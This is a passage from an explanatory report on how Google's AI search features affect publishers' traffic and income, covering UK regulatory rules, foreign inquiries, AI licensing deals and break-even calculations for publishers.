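The CMA concluded that separate crawlers would be about as effective as better controls. Even with separate crawlers, Google could pass a page from its search index to its AI systems internally, so someone would have to monitor those systems under either approach.

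The deciding argument against a separate crawler was cost. A second crawler would have to fetch much of the web again, and even a small extra load on each site adds up across an index of several billion websites. Publishers pointed out that Google already runs several crawlers and that OpenAI and Microsoft use separate ones. But Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, according to figures the CMA cites, compared with 3.3% for Google's image crawler and 4.3% for its other crawlers, so the smaller crawlers are a poor guide to the cost of duplicating the main one. Microsoft, which runs a rival search engine, also told the regulator that separation would be disproportionate.

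The argument about internal transfers is persuasive. The cost comparison is less certain because it relies partly on Google's own estimates, though the regulator made a rough check of its own. A drawback of the chosen system is that publishers can't see from their logs how Google uses a page after fetching it, so they have to rely on Google's reports and the regulator's checks.

### Fair ranking

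A second set of rules, the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), followed on 17 June. Google must rank organic results, including those inside AI features, by objective criteria that don't discriminate between sites. It must not consider whether a publisher buys advertising, has a commercial agreement with Google or has exercised a legal right.

Google must also judge its own content by the same criteria as everyone else's. This rule could matter for AI Overviews, which cite YouTube more often than ordinary results link to it. Videos may suit some questions better, so this difference doesn't show that Google is breaking the rule. New features are exempt from the rule for up to six months while Google tests where to place them.

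According to the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice*, the rules also cover where ordinary results appear relative to AI features. Google therefore needs an objective reason to put an overview above the links, but it could presumably argue that searchers find the overview more useful. The rules don't cover paid results.

Publishers will get more warning of changes:

| Type of change | Example | Minimum notice |
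|---|---|---|
| One that publishers can respond to | A ban on interfering with the browser's back button | 30 business days |
| A significant change that Google can explain but publishers can't do much about | The new search box announced in May 2026 | 15 business days |

Google must tell the CMA if at least 50 publishers complain about a change within 30 business days of its full introduction. The complaints must concern market harm that wasn't the purpose of the change, so a complaint that a site has merely fallen below a rival doesn't count. Google must also offer a way to settle disputes with sites that its staff have removed from the search index.

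### What the British rules leave out

The British rules don't require Google to pay publishers, but they let publishers withhold content. The CMA expects this to strengthen publishers' bargaining position and give Google more reason to offer them money. Google has started a pilot that pays roughly 100 publishers, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026).

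Some publishers told the regulator that overviews are now so prominent that opting out would do them too much harm. Google says that summaries make Search better and that publishers who disagree have controls. Those controls now exist, which weakens the complaint that publishers can't refuse at all. The claim that summaries make Search better is harder to support, since the browser experiment found no measurable gain in satisfaction.

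Publishers still have a good argument that each of them has little bargaining power on its own. Google can usually produce an overview without any one site, so it has little reason to pay a site that withdraws to return. Publishers would have more leverage if they threatened to withdraw together, but an agreement between competitors to withhold their content could itself raise problems under competition law.

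Publishers also can't count on a rival search engine as an alternative to Google. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, expected the British proposals as a whole to change search market shares only marginally. It therefore considered the publisher rules an important way to limit the effects of Google's power.

DMG Media and the consumer group Which? asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. Others wanted Google to ask permission before using any content for AI, instead of leaving publishers to opt out. Cohen and Davies called for compulsory licensing. They argued that a right to refuse or demand a fee isn't enough, because European publishers had received such a right under a copyright directive and were still too weak to use it well against Google.

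The regulator has postponed a decision on payment. It says it will introduce measures on a "fair exchange of value" if they are needed, and it will watch whether Google makes deals with publishers. If Google makes few, the case for compulsory payment terms will be stronger. Any such terms would apply only to Google, because the regulator's power depends on Google's position in search. The current rules place no equivalent duties on OpenAI, and Google complained that they could leave it more restricted than its AI rivals.

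### Inquiries in Europe, Brazil and India

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in Search. The investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube videos for AI. Opening an investigation is not a finding against Google, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing it. In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority said it would take the case into account when it reviews its own rules.

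European law may suit publishers better than American law. It bars dominant companies from imposing unfair trading conditions, so the Commission wouldn't need to prove that Google had agreed to send visits in exchange for content. From August 2026, Google's worldwide opt-out partly addresses the complaint that publishers can't refuse the use of their content, but not the complaint that they aren't paid for it.

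Brazil and India began investigating Google's treatment of publishers before AI Overviews existed. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened an inquiry in 2019 into Google's use of news content in search. India's Competition Commission ordered an investigation in January 2022, after an association of digital news publishers complained about Google's terms and its sharing of advertising income. The inquiries initially covered headlines, extracts and advertising, so their value to publishers now depends on how far the authorities extend them to AI answers.

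## Payment records and income that does not depend on search

Google pays some publishers for AI answers, although no court or regulator has ordered it to. Small sites in Google's test have earned less than $1,000 over several months, while a few large publishers earn millions of dollars a year from AI companies. For most sites, readers who return without searching are a more realistic source of income than licensing content to AI companies.

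### What each kind of payment counts

| Type of payment | What counts | Who sets the price | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed licence | Access for a set period, however much the AI company uses | The two companies negotiate | Contract |
| Payment per use | Each use of an article in an AI product | The terms of the deal or marketplace | Contract, based on usage records |
| Payment per crawl | Each page a crawler fetches | The publisher | A network turns away crawlers that don't pay |
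| Revenue share | A publisher's part in a product that earns money | Usually the AI company | Contract, based on the AI company's records |
| Really Simple Licensing | Whatever the publisher's terms specify, such as crawls or answers | The publisher, or a collective acting for it | AI companies' agreement, network blocking or a lawsuit |

People Inc., which owns PEOPLE and Allrecipes, has a lump-sum deal with OpenAI and a pay-per-use deal with Microsoft. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, called the OpenAI deal "all you can eat" and the Microsoft deal "a la carte", according to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*. Microsoft's marketplace is meant to pay publishers when AI products use their content, according to MediaPost's *IAC Reports Slight Q3 Revenue Decline, People Inc. Joins Microsoft's Publisher Marketplace*. A lump sum is predictable, but the publisher earns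 nothing extra if the AI company uses its articles ten times as much as expected.

Cloudflare began a private test of payment per crawl in July 2025. The publisher sets one price per request for its whole site. A crawler whose operator agrees to the price gets the page, and any other crawler gets a "payment required" error. Cloudflare collects the money.

A publisher can check the number of crawls in its own server logs, but crawls are a poor measure of use. An AI company might fetch the gardening site's dandelion page once, store it, and use it in 1,000 answers. Under payment per use, the company would pay for all 1,000, but the publisher would have to trust the company's records, because those answers don't appear in the publisher's logs.

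In August 2025, Perplexity promised publishers 80% of the income from Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription, and set aside $42.5 million to start with. It said it would divide the money according to visits, citations and use by AI agents. Each subscriber would bring in $4 a month for all the publishers together, so a million subscribers would bring in $48 million a year.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo and People Inc., is a standard for stating licence terms in a form that software can read. A site adds a line to robots.txt that points to its licence. The licence can allow free use with credit, or require a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee per answer. A non-profit collective negotiates for sites that join, much as music societies do for songwriters.

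The price in an RSL file is only an asking price until an AI company agrees to pay it, and no large AI company had publicly committed to the standard when it launched. The file can't stop a crawler, so a publisher needs network-level blocking or a good legal claim to enforce its terms.

### What the large deals pay

News Corp's deal with OpenAI, signed in 2024, is worth $250 million over five years, according to Digiday. That averages $50 million a year, or about half a percent of News Corp's annual revenue, based on its latest quarter. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. OpenAI also signed deals with Axios, the Guardian and the Washington Post that year, without disclosing the sums.

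An AI company may be paying these fees partly for a large archive, fast delivery of news or protection from a lawsuit, so they don't necessarily reflect lost visits. Publishers may still want the deals because they have lost traffic. Mike Reed, the chief executive of USA TODAY Co., told analysts that the company had focused on licensing because "we don't see the traffic coming back".

Small sites rarely get such offers. Negotiating separate contracts with thousands of gardening sites would cost an AI company more than most of their pages are worth to it, especially when the sites give similar advice. Payment per crawl and RSL avoid that cost because any site can post a price. But a crawler can still skip a site that charges for its dandelion advice and read a free one.

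### Google's payment programmes

The largest of Google's new payment programmes, the News AI pilot, doesn't pay for AI Overviews. It began in December 2025 with a small group of newspapers, including the Washington Post and the Guardian. It had over 200 publications by June 2026 and over 400 by 15 October, when CNN, Axios and the Financial Times joined. Google pays the members, but BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the terms.

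The pilot pays publishers for features in Google News. According to *Google News GAI Features* (Schwartz, 2026), these include previews of popular articles, audio briefings and illustrated cards, all with links to the publisher. A newspaper in the pilot may therefore be paid for an audio briefing but not for an AI Overview that draws on the same story.

The fee may also cover more than those features. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* reports that Google was asking members for broad rights over their content, apparently including its use for training. The article cites a report by The Information, which relied on one unnamed source. A newspaper that accepted those terms couldn't later sell Google the same rights separately.

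Google also pays more than 5,500 European publications to display their content in Search, including in its AI features, according to Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*. He doesn't say how much Google pays. The programme, called Extended News Previews, covers only news publishers, so it doesn't help a European gardening site.

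The AI contribution pilot is the programme that pays for AI answers more generally. It covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app, and is open to more than news publishers. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* put the number of participants at roughly 100. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, quotes what some of them have earned:

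| Participant | Reported earnings |
|---|---|
| One publisher that joined early | Over $1 million a year |
| One publisher that joined a few months earlier | About $50,000 to $60,000 so far |
| Smaller sites | Under $1,000 over several months |

For several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than 0.1% of their advertising income. Schwartz's headline applies that figure to all 100 publishers, but the source passage gives it only for those sites. The publisher with over $1 million a year gets a larger share of its revenue from the pilot.

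Google pays for a page only when it judges that the page contributed significantly while the model was generating the answer. According to its help page, pages that only confirm facts or receive a link afterwards don't qualify. Because Google adds many links after writing an answer, the gardening site could have a prominent citation and earn nothing from it.

Publishers cannot check these judgements. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, report that participants see a monthly total but not how Google calculated it. Some participants told The Information that their payments rose and fell from month to month for no stated reason.

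A publisher can leave Google's pilot at any time, so a small site invited to join has little to lose unless the terms limit its legal rights. The pilot has appealed more to small and midsize publishers than to large ones, which can hope for a better deal. Critics told Digiday that it looks like a "legal fig leaf", while Google describes it as an early test of how to reward good content. Both descriptions could be true, since the British regulator will consider Google's deals with publishers when it decides whether to impose payment terms.

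### A break-even example

The gardening site can work out what a licence would have to pay by multiplying its lost visits by what each visit earns. Figures marked "assumed" in this example are invented.

| Quantity | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits before the loss | 100,000, half of them from Google | Assumed |
| Share of Google visits lost | 30% | Earlier estimate for a site with 80% of its Google clicks exposed to overviews |
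| Visits lost a month | 15,000 | 50,000 × 30% |
| Revenue per 1,000 visits | $20 | Assumed |
| Income lost a month | $300 | 15 × $20 |
| Pages that AI crawlers fetch a month | 20,000 | Assumed |
| Break-even licence fee | $3,600 a year | 12 × $300 |
| Break-even price per crawl | 1.5 cents | $300 / 20,000 |

A price of 1.5 cents per request would be enough only if every company crawling the site paid. If the companies willing to pay made only a quarter of the requests, and the others stopped crawling, the price would have to be 6 cents. Raising it might drive away some of the remaining buyers.

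Google's pilot would bring in far less than $300. The site's remaining 85,000 visits earn $1,700 a month, and 0.1% of that is $1.70.

Charging per crawl would also bill the wrong companies. In this example, the site lost visits because of Google's AI Overviews, but it can't charge Google's crawler without risking its ordinary search traffic. It can charge OpenAI's crawlers, but OpenAI has less reason to pay for visits lost to Google.

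### A break-even check on People Inc.'s accounts

People Inc. publishes enough figures for a rough version of the same calculation. Rijo reports that visits to its 19 main sites fell by 560 million, from 2.17 billion to 1.61 billion, between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Its licensing revenue rose by about $17.3 million, or 49%, to $52.7 million. The extra licensing revenue made up for the lost visits if they were worth less than about $31 per thousand.

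They probably were. The company's digital revenue rose by $5.3 million overall, but its digital revenue excluding licensing fell by about $12 million, or $21 for every thousand visits lost. That figure is probably too low, because growth in events and other businesses offset some of the loss.

An average visit seems to be worth much more than that. *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に* (久遠, 2026), an article on a Japanese media trade site, reports that 43% of People Inc.'s digital revenue no longer depends on visits to its sites. The other 57% is about $164 million, or roughly $102 per thousand visits to the main sites. The per-visit figure is somewhat too high because the revenue comes from more than 40 brands, while the visits counted are only those to the main sites.

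One explanation for the gap is that search visitors are worth less than others. In October 2025, a spokesperson told AdExchanger that Google search supplied just under a third of People Inc.'s visits but about 18% of its digital revenue. Reed has called search visitors the least valuable to USA TODAY Co.'s advertisers. People Inc. may also have earned more from each remaining visitor.

The licensing gain also includes payments from Apple News, which shows articles to its own readers, and the company doesn't separate these from AI payments in its results. Adweek reported in 2024 that OpenAI would pay the company at least $16 million a year, or about $4 million a quarter. Microsoft and others have since added to that, but AI companies may still account for well under half of the $52.7 million.

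### Who grew and who cut jobs in 2026

Some publishers grew in the third quarter of 2026, even as they lost search visits. These results, mostly from Rijo, are changes on a year earlier:

| Company | Result | Cuts |
|---|---|---|
| People Inc. | Digital revenue up 2%, print revenue down 16% | 195 jobs |
| Ziff Davis | Revenue down 5.6% | Headcount to fall 10% by the end of the year |
| USA TODAY Co. | Revenue down 7.4% | $100 million a year in costs |
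| News Corp | Revenue up 6%, profit from its news division down 40% | |
| Reddit | Advertising revenue up 54% | |

People Inc. blames AI search for most of its lost visits. This is plausible because the company said AI Overviews had reached 82% penetration, and many of its sites offer recipes, health advice and definitions, which a summary can easily replace. The job cuts are harder to attribute to AI search. Print revenue fell by $25 million, about twice the net fall in digital revenue outside licensing, and AI search doesn't directly explain the print decline.

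The company had also cut 226 jobs in October 2025, after hiring 320 people in a year. It said then that it needed new skills, according to Axios' *People Inc. laying off 226 people* (2025). Some of those laid off may have done work that depended on search, but the totals don't show how many.

The link between lost visits and lost jobs is even less certain at Ziff Davis. AI now writes more than 90% of its proposed code changes, so the company may need fewer programmers. One of its health sites also lost market share. Ziff Davis might have cut some of these jobs even if Google had sent as many visitors as before.

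At USA TODAY Co., revenue from the advertising that depends most on search visitors fell 32%, to about $100 million a year. That implies a loss of around $47 million, less than half of the planned savings. The company also gave causes other than search for that loss, so fewer search visits can explain only part of the cuts.

Chegg, the education company whose lawsuit against Google failed, is a clearer case of damage from AI, but not from AI search specifically. In October 2025 it announced that it would cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff, and Fortune (2025) reports that it blamed both students' use of AI and lower Google traffic. A student who gets homework help from a chatbot no longer needs Chegg, even if Google still sends other students there.

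News Corp's rising revenue doesn't show that its newspapers have avoided the effects of AI search, because the company also sells business information, books and property listings. The newspapers' falling profit suggests they are under some pressure, although search may not be the cause.

*Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit's advertising revenue reached $847 million while its daily users stalled at 130.3 million, so the growth came mainly from earning more per user. Having a community that people visit for its own sake probably helps, but Reddit could struggle to repeat this growth if its audience starts to shrink.

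### What large publishers can build

A large publisher can spread its income across many businesses. People Inc. sells events, makes video series and runs apps, and in August 2026 it was introducing digital subscriptions (Tobitt, 2026, *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'*). Vogel still considered visits from Google worth having. Ziff Davis is moving towards video, email, apps and shopping through social media.

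Some of this income depends on other companies instead of Google Search. People Inc. said in October 2025 that views of its work on services such as Apple News, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok had grown by more than 50% in two years. Any of those services could change what it shows or pays, as Google did, and Google owns YouTube. Subscriptions, events and email lists are safer because the publisher deals with its readers directly.

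Subscriptions suit some publishers much better than others. Programmatic Spain's *Los grandes publishers crecen en ingresos* lists the New York Times among the companies whose revenue was still growing in November 2026, though it expected slower growth. Far more people will pay for reporting or puzzles they want every day than for a site they need once a year for advice on dandelions.

### What a small site can build

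A small site can't put on a national conference or wait years for a copyright case, but it also needs much less money. To replace its $300 a month, the gardening site would need 60 readers paying $5 a month, before payment fees. That is roughly one paying reader for every 1,400 of its remaining monthly visits, which is plausible for a site with loyal readers but hard for one that people visit only once.

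The paid part has to offer something an overview can't, such as a planting calendar for the reader's own garden, a monthly question session or a members' forum. Each takes time to run. If the owner spends ten extra hours a month on it, $300 a month works out to $30 an hour. A free newsletter takes less work and can earn money from a local nursery's advertisement or links to recommended tools.

Video is another option. AI Overviews often cite YouTube, and a video of someone pulling up a dandelion shows things that text can't. But a new channel may take a long time to earn anything, and the owner would again depend on Google for both viewers and payment.

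Results from large companies are weak evidence of how often small sites succeed in earning income that doesn't depend on search. Hobbyists don't publish quarterly accounts, and those who give up often leave their old pages online, so even closures are hard to count. Successful newsletter writers are much easier to find than people who tried and stopped.

Income from outside search still depends partly on search, because many subscribers first find a site there. Suppose one in 500 Google visits to the gardening site leads to a newsletter signup. The original 50,000 monthly visits would bring 100 new readers a month, and the remaining 35,000 would bring 70. A site that still gets plenty of search visitors should therefore start its newsletter now, while it has more people to invite, rather than wait until it needs the income.
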